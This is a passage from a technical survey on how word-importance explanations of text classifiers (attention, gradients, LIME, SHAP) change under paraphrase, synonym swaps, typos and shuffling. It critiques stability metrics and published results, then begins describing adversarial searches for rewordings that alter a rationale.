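A recent measure shows what happens without any matching. The Explanation Stability Score of Sakib and colleagues uses SHAP, a method that estimates each word's contribution by hiding many combinations of words. It takes the lists of scores $u$ and $v$ for two texts with the same label, computes their cosine similarity, and averages over all $N$ such pairs:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(u,v)} \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

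The two texts in a pair are different reviews with the same label. The paper doesn't describe a step for matching their words. Every text is padded or cut to a fixed length, so all the lists of scores are equally long. The cosine then pairs scores by position, multiplying the first score in one review by the first score in the other, and so on.

A method might score the words in "superb acting throughout" as (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) and those in "the acting is superb" as (0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9). Both rationales put most of the weight on "superb". If the scores are compared by position, with a zero added to the shorter list, their cosine similarity is only 0.06. If "superb" is matched with "superb" and "acting" with "acting", it is 0.99. Comparing by position would also give a similarity of 1 to a useless rule that assigns equal scores to the first three words of every text.

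On single-sentence film reviews, the score for BERT fell from 0.110 to 0.095 when WordNet synonyms replaced words with a probability of 20%. Sakib and colleagues report a p-value of 0.021 and conclude that paraphrasing makes explanations less stable. But their algorithm, as the paper describes it, computes the score once among the original texts and once among the reworded texts, and never compares a text with its own rewording. The drop would then mean that reviews with the same label had slightly less similar scores at the same positions after the swaps. This could happen because some substitutes split into more pieces and shifted the positions, or because some had the wrong sense. The drop therefore doesn't show how many rationales changed when their own texts were reworded.

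The paper also doesn't include the score expected by chance. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the score was 0.006 before any rewording, so there was little similarity for rewording to reduce.

### Measures of agreement

With the words matched, there are many ways to score the change, and they can disagree about the same pair. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, print a pair in which "film" becomes "movie" and "horrible" becomes "terrible". Their classifier switched from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive, so the pair would not qualify for a stability test. Suppose instead that a classifier calls both of the following texts negative, with these attention weights:

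| | the | film / movie | is | plain | horrible / terrible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $a$ | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Reworded, $b$ | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The top word is the same, but "movie" has overtaken "plain".

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring words that the two rationales have in common. Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two selections together. Write $T_k(a)$ for the top $k$ words of $a$:

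$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(b)|}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(b)|}{|T_k(a) \cup T_k(b)|}$$

For $k=2$ the selections are "horrible, plain" and "terrible, movie". They share one word, so the overlap is 1/2 and the Jaccard overlap is 1/3. With $k=1$ or $k=3$ both measures would be 1. Papers do not always distinguish the two names. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a "Top-5 Overlap" that is a Jaccard overlap. Its average of 0.616 for BERT corresponds to roughly 3.8 shared words out of five, which would be 0.76 under the plain overlap formula.

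The paper's main measure is the flip rate, the share of text pairs in which the top word changes. This is easy to explain to users, but the paper's formula compares the top word's position in the two texts. On a literal reading, deleting an earlier word counts as a flip even if the top word stays the same. Matching the words between the two texts first avoids this.

Correlations use the whole list. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line:

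$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

In the example, both means are 0.2. The numerator is 0.0925 and the denominator is 0.11, so the correlation is 0.84. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, with tied words sharing the average of their ranks, and is 0.89 here. Kendall's correlation is based on how many pairs of words keep their order and how many reverse. Of the nine untied pairs, eight keep their order and one, "film" and "plain", reverses, so Kendall's correlation is (8 − 1)/9 = 0.78.

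Rank-biased overlap, which Burger and colleagues prefer, averages the top-k overlap over every depth $d$ and gives less weight to greater depths. With $A_d$ for the overlap of the top $d$ words:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

A value of $p$ near 0 puts nearly all the weight on the top word, and a value near 1 spreads it down the list. One common version extends the last overlap past the end of the lists. The overlaps in the example are 1, 1/2, 1, 1, 1, so this version gives 0.875 for $p=0.5$ and 0.955 for $p=0.9$. Burger and colleagues set $p$ so that the top five words carry 90% of the weight in long film reviews. The measure also works with lists of different lengths and words that occur in only one list, but related words still need to be matched. For the six heartburn words that the 2024 paper prints, rank-biased overlap at $p=0.5$ is 0.75 if "puked" counts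 as a new word and 0.82 if it matches "vomit".

Rank-biased overlap computes its weights from $p$ and the ranks, not from the words' scores. If the top word's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 but the ranking stays the same, the measure does not change. Burger and colleagues credit it with taking feature weights into account, but they are referring to these rank-based weights.

Jensen-Shannon divergence treats each list as a probability distribution and measures how far the two lie from their average, $m = (a+b)/2$:

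$$\text{JSD} = \frac12\sum_i a_i \log\frac{a_i}{m_i} + \frac12\sum_i b_i\log\frac{b_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical lists and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. The example gives 0.017. Small values like this are hard to interpret alone. Hu and colleagues describe the attention map as significantly changed, although the divergence for their pair is only 0.012.

| Measure | Value in the example | What leaves it unchanged |
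|---|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | Any change that keeps the same two words on top |
| Top-2 Jaccard | 0.33 | The same |
| Pearson | 0.84 | Multiplying all scores by a positive number, or adding a constant |
| Spearman | 0.89 | Any change that keeps the order |
| Kendall | 0.78 | The same |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.5$ | 0.875 | The same |
| Cosine similarity | 0.94 | Multiplying all scores by a positive number |
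| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.017 (0 is best) | Nothing, if the weights sum to one |

### Attention weights and signed scores

Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so Jensen-Shannon divergence can compare them directly. Cosine similarity can be misleading for them because none of the weights are negative, so it is high whenever both lists spread their weight over many of the same words. In the example, the original weights have a cosine similarity of 0.80 with a list that gives every word 0.2 and therefore doesn't identify any word as more important than the others.

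Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients can give negative scores, so their scores must be converted to probabilities before a divergence can compare them. One way is to take absolute values and divide by their sum, as *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) does when it compares a model's explanations at different stages of training. This discards the sign, so the scores (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, −0.4) become identical, although the second word has gone from evidence for the label to evidence against it. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity keep the sign, so they are better defaults for signed scores. The number of top words that changed sign is also worth reporting.

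Zaman and Belinkov computed a signed word score by averaging the products of gradients and embedding coordinates, and an unsigned one by taking the length of the vector of those products. The average Spearman correlation between languages was 0.06 for the signed scores and 0.72 for the unsigned ones. For Integrated Gradients, the figures were 0.19 and 0.61. The unsigned scores are more stable, but part of their agreement may come from properties that have little to do with the prediction, such as the size of a word's embedding.

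Correlation doesn't detect a proportional change in all the word scores. If every score shrinks to a tenth of its size, as could happen when the classifier's confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.55, the Pearson correlation between the old and new scores is still 1. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) accept this limitation in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, which studies agreement across training seeds. They recommend correlation for comparing many settings and box plots of the word scores for studying a single model.

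### Taking the size of the change into account

None of these measures depends on how much the text changed. A rationale that changes after one careful synonym swap seems less stable than one that changes by the same amount after a complete rewrite, and several other measures are designed to account for this.

Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, limits the size of the change. Sarpong and Commey define it as the largest distance between the scores $\phi$ for the input $x$ and for any input $y$ within a radius $r$:

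$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\lVert y-x\rVert \le r} \lVert \phi(y)-\phi(x)\rVert$$

The exact definition of max-sensitivity uses a supremum to cover cases where no single $y$ reaches the maximum. It works well for embedding noise, where the radius has a clear meaning, but less well for word swaps, which have no common unit of size. Multiplying a method's scores by ten also multiplies its max-sensitivity by ten, so comparing methods requires scaling their scores first.

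Other measures divide the change in the rationale by the change in the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the largest value of $\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert / \lVert x-x'\rVert$ over nearby inputs $x'$ with the same predicted class. This is a local version of a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply a function can change. If the ratio never exceeds $L$, the max-sensitivity within radius $r$ is at most $L \times r$.

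Ivankay and colleagues adapted the ratio to text. Their constant $k$ for a text $s$ is

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde s}\ \frac{1-\frac{1+r(\tilde s,s)}{2}}{d(\tilde s,s)}$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two rationales, $d$ is the distance between the texts, and $\tilde s$ ranges over nearby texts with the same predicted class. A higher $k$ means a less stable rationale. The top of the fraction rescales the correlation to a distance between 0 and 1. For the attention example it is 1 − (1 + 0.84)/2 = 0.08. If the text distance is 0.03, that pair gives a ratio of about 2.7. No one can check every nearby text, so they estimate the maximum with an attack, and the $k$ that it finds can only be too low.

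They usually take the text distance from a sentence encoder, rescaling the cosine similarity of the two text vectors in the same way. The ratio then depends heavily on the encoder. Their two rewordings of "press the delete key" give:

| Reworded text | Correlation of rationales | Distance of rationales | Text similarity | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hit the delete key | −0.05 | 0.525 | 0.98 | 30 |
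| newspaper the delete key | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.1 |

The rationale moved 2.6 times as far for "hit" as for "newspaper", but $k$ is 27 times as high, mostly because the text distance in the denominator is much smaller for "hit". A printed similarity of 0.98 could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, and this rounding alone could put $k$ for "hit" anywhere between 21 and 35. As the text distance approaches zero, $k$ grows without limit, even if the rationale has barely moved.

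This rewards the wrong texts when the encoder misses a change in meaning. For example, the news item in which "introduce a chip" became "launch a specification" has a $k$ of 20. Comparing $k$ between short and long texts can also be misleading, because one swap in a 200-word review will usually move the text vector much less than one swap in a five-word sentence.

Ivankay and colleagues also try measuring text distance as the relative rise in perplexity. If the new text is exactly as fluent as the old one, this distance is zero and the ratio is undefined. If it is more fluent, the distance is negative. Their formula includes a small constant to safeguard the calculation of the distance, but no safeguard for dividing by it.

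Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, put a floor $\varepsilon$ under the denominator and argue for a different measure of the change. Their reason is that similar inputs can get the same class by different routes inside the model. They illustrate this with a small network trained on points arranged in circles. Some slightly shifted points kept their class, but the network's internal vectors for them resembled those of the other class. Their three versions of relative stability share one form:

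$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\big(D(x,x'),\ \varepsilon\big)}$$

The division inside the norm is word by word. $D$ is the relative change in the input for relative input stability, the relative change in the model's internal vectors for relative representation stability, and the change in the class scores before the softmax for relative output stability. Despite the names, higher values of all three mean less stability. The output version is the easiest to apply to paraphrases, because paraphrasing can change the number of words but not the number of classes.

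In the attention example, the relative changes are 0.75 for "film", 0.40 for "plain" and 0.11 for "horrible", which combine to 0.86. For these same two rationales, relative output stability is 1.7 if the class scores moved by 0.5, but 86 if they moved by 0.01. The floor in the denominator prevents division by zero, but when the class scores change by less than the floor, the result depends mostly on the floor. The numerator has no floor. If the weight of "the" rose from 0.001 to 0.01, a change no reader would notice, its relative change of 9 would far outweigh the others.

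Agarwal and colleagues tested these measures on three tables of credit, bail and income records, not on text. They report medians on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios with such extreme values. The median for the input version was always lower than for the other two because input differences strongly influence it, so numbers from different versions are not comparable. It is safer to publish the change in the rationale and the change in the text separately, alongside any of these ratios. A scatter plot of the two changes shows whether high ratios come from large changes in the rationale or from tiny denominators.

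### Text length, ties and chance

In a long text, measures that compare the whole ranking and measures that compare only the top words can disagree completely. Suppose the top five words of a 200-word review trade places with the next five, and nothing else changes. The top-5 overlap is 0, but the Spearman correlation is 0.9998. If instead the top five words keep their places and the other 195 are shuffled at random, the overlap is 1 and the Spearman correlation is about 0.07. A user who sees only the top five words highlighted would call the rationale completely changed in the first case and unchanged in the second. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) examines how measures differ in sensitivity. Choosing one measure of each kind in advance and reporting both guards against picking whichever gives the better result afterwards.

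Length also changes what chance alone would produce. If the scores were random, the expected top-k overlap for a text of $n$ words would be $k/n$. This is 0.025 for the top five of 200 words, but 0.4 for the top two of five words, so the overlap of 0.5 in the attention example is barely better than chance. One can correct for this:

$$\text{corrected overlap} = \frac{\text{overlap} - k/n}{1-k/n}$$

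The example then scores 0.17. Correlations average zero under random shuffling, but with five words their standard deviation is 0.5, so high values often occur by chance. With 200 words, the standard deviation is 0.07.

Burger and colleagues vary $k$ with text length, using the top five words for reviews that average 230 tokens and the top two for texts that average 11. Zhang and colleagues keep $k$ at five, and the Jaccard overlap for BERT falls from 0.71 on short film reviews to 0.49 on long ones. A longer text has more words that could displace the top five, so such a drop does not necessarily mean that the model's reasoning has become less stable. Their word scores come from removing one word at a time, so the result may not carry over to attention or gradients.

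Ties need a rule fixed in advance. Hu and colleagues include a word in the top $k$ only if at most $k$ words have a score at least as high. For scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 with $k=2$, this selects only the first word, and the overlap of the rationale with itself is 1/2. Zhang and colleagues pick the leftmost of the tied words, which avoids random flips but can create false stability. If a classifier is so confident that removing any single word leaves its probability at 1.00, all the words tie, the rule selects the first word in both texts, and the flip rate is zero. Zhang and colleagues repeat their analysis on pairs with an unchanged label, partly to rule out effects of extreme confidence, but such ties would remain. Counting the ties and averaging the overlap over all the ways of breaking them is better.

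A chance baseline should also reflect the fact that rationales for ordinary sentences have a lot in common. Words like "the" and "is" often score low in both texts, so two rationales can correlate without agreeing on anything important. Several baselines, from weak to strict, are useful:

- Shuffle the scores or the word links at random.
- Shuffle the scores only among words of the same part of speech.
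- Give each word its average score over the whole dataset, and measure how well this fixed list agrees with the rationale of the reworded text. If it agrees as well as the original rationale does, the stability comes from the vocabulary and tells us little about the individual text.

The other end of the scale should come from running the explanation method twice on the unchanged text and comparing the two rationales. A catalogue of explanation metrics by DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, says that repeated runs matter only for methods with a random component. Attention and gradients normally have none at prediction time, so a clear difference between two runs points to a mistake, such as leaving on the random dropout used in training. LIME does have a random component, so it needs this baseline. With BERT on long film reviews, Burger and colleagues found that 83%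 of LIME's top five words stayed in the top five when the text was unchanged. This fell to 80% with random swaps and 72% with their attack. Without the baseline, one would attribute the whole 28% loss to the attack, although 17 of those percentage points occur with no rewording.

### Reporting the results

An average overlap of 0.8 can mean that every rationale lost one word in five, or that four in five rationales were untouched and the rest changed completely. Users face very different risks in the two cases. Burger and colleagues plot the full distribution and find that the rationales for some documents are much easier to change than others. A histogram, or the median with the 10th and 90th percentiles, would show the spread well enough for most purposes.

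When each text has several rewordings, the results should include the average and the worst value per text, since a mean over all pairs hides the texts that fail only once. Error bars should come from resampling whole texts together with all their rewordings. Zhang and colleagues resample pairs, and for BERT on long film reviews they report a flip rate of 0.590 with a 95% interval from 0.574 to 0.607. That is about the width expected from 3,600 independent cases, but the cases are 18 altered versions of each of 200 texts, and versions of the same text may well behave alike. In the extreme case where all versions of a text behave identically, the interval would run from about 0.52 to 0.66.

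Anyone reporting a stability figure should also state the matching rule, the share of the total score on unmatched words, the tie rule, the value of $k$ or $p$, and how signs were treated, because a figure such as 0.8 is hard to interpret without them.

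## Measuring rationales under ordinary rewording and reordering

People who reword a text are rarely trying to disturb a rationale. They mistype a word, choose a synonym or move a clause to the front of the sentence. Few experiments have measured what such changes do to attention weights or gradient-based scores. The two main ones point in different directions, and for some kinds of change direct measurements are hard to find at all:

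| Change to the text | Attention weights | Gradient-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, hidden words | No figures found | Five models, three datasets |
| Synonym swaps | One attention layer added to BERT, four datasets | The same five models |
| Whole-sentence paraphrases | No figures found | Translations only |
| New word order | A few heads, without a systematic comparison | No figures found |

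### Noisy text and gradient-based scores

Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma ran the broadest test of gradient-based scores in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024). They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA (110 to 125 million parameters each) and GPT-2 and OPT (about 350 million each) as classifiers. They tested the classifiers on 62 film-review sentences, 1,659 tweets with sentiment labels and 1,142 social media posts with hate-speech labels.

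They then changed between 5% and 95% of the words in each text, in one of seven ways. This is what happened to "artful" in "an artful intelligent film":

| Kind of noise | "Artful" becomes |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring key on the keyboard | artdul |
| Random replacement of a character | artfjl |
| Random extra character | artfuVl |
| Digits and symbols for letters (leetspeak) | @r7fu1 |
| Synonym | disingenuous |
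| Mask | a marker for a hidden word |
| Unknown word | a marker for a word outside the vocabulary |

They picked the words at random, by the importance people had assigned to them, or by their gradients. Only the random choice resembles ordinary noise, but none of the three methods is designed to find the change that disturbs a rationale most.

The experiment did not include attention. It tested four other attribution methods: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several copies of the text with random noise in the embeddings, and guided backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass. For each method, Marjanović and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the word scores for the clean text and for the text with 5% noise.

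The study concludes that realistic noise has a minimal effect on performance and explanations, while masking has a drastic one. Synonym swaps did disturb most of the word scores less than leetspeak did. But masking's drastic effect was mainly on accuracy and on the agreement between the rationales and the words people had marked. Leetspeak disturbed the word scores most in BERT and OPT, leetspeak and the unknown-word marker did in RoBERTa and GPT-2, and masking did only in ELECTRA.

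Masking is a poor test of stability. When a marker replaces "artful" and "intelligent", the text loses that praise, so the rationale should change. The experiment also did not require the predicted label to stay the same. The kinds of noise that lowered the correlation tended to lower accuracy too, and the rationales were less stable on the hate-speech posts, where the classifiers were only 66% to 70% accurate. Some of the change in the rationales therefore probably reflects real changes in the classifiers' behavior.

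Marjanović and colleagues suggest using this link as a warning sign. If a small amount of noise changes the rationale a lot, the prediction may be fragile even though the classifier is confident. Confidence alone can be a bad guide. Under leetspeak, BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell steeply while its uncertainty hardly rose. They also found that the scores do not simply shift to the odd-looking words, since the correlation between a word's score and whether it had been changed was always below 0.3 in absolute value.

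The word "minimal" calls for some caution, partly because the correlations appear only in charts, but mainly because many film-review sentences have fewer than 20 words. Five percent of such a text is less than one word, so the procedure left it unchanged. An unchanged text has a correlation of 1 with itself under any method without a random component, so these texts can raise the average. If half the texts were unchanged and the other half had a correlation of 0.6, the average would be 0.8.

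The average for the synonym condition mixes trivial edits with changes of meaning. Its rules replace "a" with "the", "7" with "seven" and one punctuation mark with another, none of which tests much, but they also replace "artful" with "disingenuous", which turns praise into criticism. The ranking of the kinds of noise is more trustworthy than the level of the correlations, because the short texts affect every kind in the same way.

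Integrated Gradients was the most stable method for BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. For GPT-2 it was SmoothGrad, and for OPT both SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did well. With half the words changed, SmoothGrad's scores for these two larger models still correlated well with the originals. But even on clean text, its scores for these models agreed poorly with the words people marked. The scores may have stayed similar because they don't depend much on the words.

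### One synonym and an attention layer

The figures for attention look far more alarming. Hu and colleagues put a single attention layer on top of BERT, replaced randomly chosen words with their closest synonyms, and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attention weights before and after. They developed a more stable kind of attention, but the figures below are for ordinary, unmodified attention. The first column gives the divergence after they added a little random noise to the embedding of one token:

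| Dataset | Embedding noise | One synonym | Two synonyms | Three synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.024 | 0.628 | 0.628 | 0.618 |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.005 | 0.315 | 0.343 | 0.326 |
| Hate speech | 0.036 | 0.491 | 0.435 | 0.387 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 0.010 | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.564 |

To get a feeling for the numbers (the maximum is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$), suppose that a share $q$ of the attention weight moves to words that had none before, while the rest stays where it was. The divergence is then

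$$\text{JSD} = q \ln 2$$

A value of 0.628 corresponds to moving 91% of the weight, and 0.315 to moving 45%. Replacing one random word in an average text from the Emotion dataset, about 91 words long, would therefore redirect nearly all of the attention.

This is hard to believe, and other figures in the table add to the doubt. If each swap disturbed the attention, three swaps should disturb it more than one. The divergence on Emotion has little room to increase, but on SST it has plenty, and on hate speech it falls. SST and Rotten Tomatoes also contain the same kind of text, since SST's sentences come from the Rotten Tomatoes collection, yet one divergence is nearly twice the other. The rows for the modified kinds of attention repeat the figures from a table on embedding noise almost exactly, so there may have been a mistake in compiling the results.

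Shifted token positions could be part of the explanation. The paper describes no step for matching words between the original and changed texts, so substitutes that split into several tokens may have shifted the later tokens. Suppose a single token holds 90% of the attention and moves from fifth to sixth place. A comparison by position would give a divergence of about 0.62, although the model still attends to the same word. Embedding noise doesn't move any tokens, which would fit the low values in the first column. But shifted positions would not explain why three swaps have no more effect than one.

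The classifier's predictions may also have changed, because Hu and colleagues did not restrict the comparison to texts whose prediction stayed the same. They report how far the predicted probabilities moved as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities and cannot exceed 1. Their averages for word swaps lie between 2.0 and 3.9. If these are percentages, the predictions hardly moved and the attention really was unstable, but the paper's examples don't support that reading. The distances printed for two pairs of texts are 0.230 and 2.321, while the printed probabilities give distances of 0.59 and 1.00. We can't tell from these figures how often the label changed.

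In the second of those pairs, embedding noise changed the prediction for "This film is just plain horrible" from 99.9% negative to 99.9% positive, while the divergence between the attention weights was only 0.024. By that measure the rationale was very stable, even though the prediction had reversed.

In tests by Burger and colleagues, random synonym swaps hardly changed LIME's top five words. LIME is a different method, and attention could well be more sensitive. Still, the figures from Hu and colleagues are better treated as a reason to repeat the experiment than as an estimate of how much attention usually changes. A repeat should match the words, keep only pairs whose probability barely changes, and include BERT's own attention heads, because a result for one added layer may not hold for them.

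### Whole-sentence paraphrases

Synonym swaps are a narrow kind of rewording, and published measurements of attention rationales under paraphrases that also change the grammar are hard to find. For gradients, the closest work is Zaman and Belinkov's study of translations, where unsigned scores agreed much better across languages than signed scores, which agreed only weakly. Scores would probably agree more across English paraphrases, because a translation also makes the model work in a language that it may represent less well.

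Results that researchers label "paraphrase" usually concern something other than paraphrase. Sakib and colleagues found that the Explanation Stability Score fell by 9% to 23% in all twelve comparisons, which covered three models and two sets of film reviews. But their "paraphrases" were WordNet substitutions, and they never calculated the score by comparing a review with its own rewording.

Work on large language models tests changes closer to real paraphrasing. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests an attribution method called RISE on models that generate text token by token, after paraphrasing, reordering or duplicating parts of the prompt. Under paraphrase, the Spearman correlation between the old and new scores was 0.69 and the top-5 overlap was 0.86. On average, between 4.3 and 4.6 of the top five stayed there, depending on how overlap was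 calculated. A user who looks only at the top five would miss some of the change in the full ranking.

These numbers are encouraging, but RISE is a new method designed to handle repeated information in a prompt. In some comparisons, its ranking was modestly less stable than those of competing methods. The older methods may therefore do no worse on paraphrases, though the comparisons combine several kinds of change to the prompt.

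In another recent experiment, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026, *Beyond Unsafe Detection*) tested whether an explanation is still correct after a paraphrase. They trained a model to locate the evidence in conversations where a chatbot eventually gave an unsafe answer, and scored it with F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the evidence and marks little else. When they paraphrased the user's messages, F1 fell from 61.9 to 46.9 for picking out the right messages, but only from 91.4 to 88.0 for picking out the right passages. So rewording can affect a coarse explanation much more than a fine one. However, this model learned from labelled examples to mark evidence, so we can infer little from it about attention weights or gradients in an ordinary classifier.

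One could fill this gap with little work by collecting English paraphrases that people have checked, matching the words in each original to those in its paraphrase with an alignment tool, and computing attention and gradient rationales for both versions. Adding a few versions of the same texts with only one word replaced by a synonym would show whether the many results on synonym swaps also hold for the way people rewrite text.

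### Predictions on shuffled text

For reordering, the best evidence is about predictions. Pham and colleagues trained classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, on six tasks with two classes each. They kept the examples that a classifier got right, balanced the classes, and shuffled one sentence in each example. Guessing would give 50%. The classifiers were still right this often:

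| Task | Single words shuffled | Groups of three shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 56.4% |
| Does one text imply the other? (RTE) | 75.7% | 85.2% |
| Are the two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2% | 89.0% |
| Do the two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 89.4% |
| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 90.6% |
| Does the text answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 95.3% |

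CoLA is a useful check because it asks classifiers to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and shuffling destroys the grammar. The classifiers sensibly called most shuffled sentences ungrammatical, although this counts as an error for the half of the examples labeled grammatical. This shows that they can detect wrong word order when the task requires it. On the other tasks, their predictions mostly stayed the same, and average confidence on film reviews only dropped from 0.99 to 0.96.

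In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) ran a harsher test (this is a different Sinha from the one behind *Perturbing Inputs*). The task was to decide whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. They made 100 shuffled versions of each example, in which no word in either sentence kept its place. For 98.7% of the examples, RoBERTa labelled at least one shuffled version correctly. This often-repeated figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a classifier guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

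Their other measure is more informative. Among examples that RoBERTa classified correctly, it also classified 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly. A classifier that ignored word order would score 100%, and guessing would give about 33%. RoBERTa is closer to ignoring order than to guessing, but nearly three in ten shuffles changed its answer. InferSent, an older network that is less accurate on normal text, scored 84.2%. Neither paper measures whether attention or gradient rationales change along with these predictions.

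### When a rationale should survive shuffling

An unchanged rationale for a shuffled sentence can look suspicious, but it is correct if the classifier ignores word order.

For gradients, take a classifier that adds up the word embeddings and computes the class score from the sum:

$$s = f(e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n)$$

Shuffling the words leaves the sum unchanged, so the score and all of its gradients stay the same. Each word keeps its gradient-times-input score wherever it goes. (Gradient norm behaves strangely here. The gradient is the same vector for every word, so all the words tie. The rationale is perfectly stable and contains no information about which word mattered.)

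Attention works in a similar way. A transformer like BERT learns about word order from position vectors, which it adds to the word embeddings. Without them, shuffling the tokens would simply shuffle the rows of the queries and keys. If the matrix $P$ performs the shuffle, the new attention matrix is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(PQ)(PK)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) = P A P^\top$$

The new attention matrix is the old one with its rows and columns reordered. The attention weight from "acting" to "superb" is the same, but in a different cell. The layer's output is also reordered in the same way, so the same holds in every later layer. A rationale built from these weights would give each word the same score as before, as long as scores are compared by word rather than by position.

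Real classifiers receive position vectors and make some use of them. When the words are reordered, a classifier can reach the same label in a different way, so an unchanged label does not prove that it did not use word order. One has to measure whether rationales follow the words to their new positions.

### Do word scores follow the words?

Pham and colleagues, using LIME, come closest to measuring how rationales change under ordinary rewording and reordering. For each task, they took 100 examples that a RoBERTa classifier labelled correctly in five different shuffles, and computed word scores before and after shuffling. The average absolute score per word fell by 0.036 on CoLA and 0.019 on RTE, but by only about 0.008 on the other four tasks. They conclude that on those four tasks, shuffling a word's surroundings barely changes its contribution.

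The average score cannot show whether the rationale stayed the same after shuffling. If three words have scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 before shuffling and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 afterwards, the average is 0.3 both times, although the top word has changed. A correlation or top-k overlap for each text would have measured this directly. Selecting only examples that keep their label through five shuffles also favours stability, since word order matters least in those examples.

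Their other evidence still makes the conclusion plausible, at least for film reviews. About 57% of the top-ranked words appeared in a dictionary of positive and negative words. When the top word was positive, the review was always positive, and when it was negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. Word order should have little effect on a classifier that relies on one word like "thrilling". RoBERTa gave "the film's performances are thrilling" and three scrambled versions of it the same confidence of 1.00.

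In RoBERTa classifiers that decide whether a text answers a question, Pham and colleagues found that 15 of the 144 attention heads link similar words in the two texts, such as "manage" and "managed". In their printed examples, one of these heads still links these words after the question has been shuffled. Switching off the 15 heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5% on questions that the classifier had answered correctly, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. So at least some attention weights seem to follow words when their order changes. A rationale that averages all 144 heads could behave differently, because it includes heads that may depend on position.

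Reorderings that keep the meaning, such as moving a clause to the front of the sentence, would be a fairer test for most users than random shuffling. No one appears to have compared attention or gradient rationales before and after such changes.

Classifiers that are sensitive to word order would make a useful control. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) made BERT-based models more sensitive to word order by training them to classify shuffled texts as invalid. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues trained RoBERTa to make its predictions on shuffled texts as uncertain as possible. The share of examples with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal text stayed at about 91%. One could give the ordinary and the retrained model the same shuffled sentences and compute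 the word scores for the original class in both. If words keep their scores after shuffling equally well in the two models, the attribution method does not reflect a large difference in how the models treat word order.

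## Searching for the rewording that changes a rationale most

Tests with ordinary rewordings estimate how much a rationale usually changes, but they can miss a rewording that changes it completely. Several groups have written programs to search for such rewordings, drawing on research into adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a model give a wrong answer. These programs try to change the rationale as much as possible while keeping the model's answer the same.

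Write $A(x)$ for the rationale of a text $x$, $f(x)$ for the predicted class, and $V(x)$ for the set of rewordings that keep the meaning. The worst rewording is

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x' \in V(x)} d\big(A(x'), A(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = f(x)$$

where $d$ is a distance between rationales. Trying every rewording is hopeless for all but the shortest texts. A 45-word news item with 15 substitutes for each word has more than $10^{19}$ versions with nine words replaced, and each version needs its own rationale. The programs therefore take shortcuts.

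### How TextExplanationFooler works

The program behind the "friday-night arousal" review is TextExplanationFooler, by Ivankay and colleagues. It needs only the classifier's outputs and the rationales, so it works the same way for attention and for gradients. Suppose a classifier calls "a clever but slow thriller" positive. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The program first hides each word in turn by setting its embedding to zero, and computes how far the rationale moves. The distance is the rescaled Pearson correlation, $1 - (1+r)/2$:

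| Hidden word | Correlation with the original rationale | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| clever | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| slow | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| thriller | 0.80 | 0.10 |

It then visits the words in this order, skipping stop words such as "a" and "but". For each word it takes the 15 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted synonym embeddings and discards those with a different part of speech, such as "cleverly". It tries each remaining candidate in the sentence:

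| Sentence | Predicted class | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
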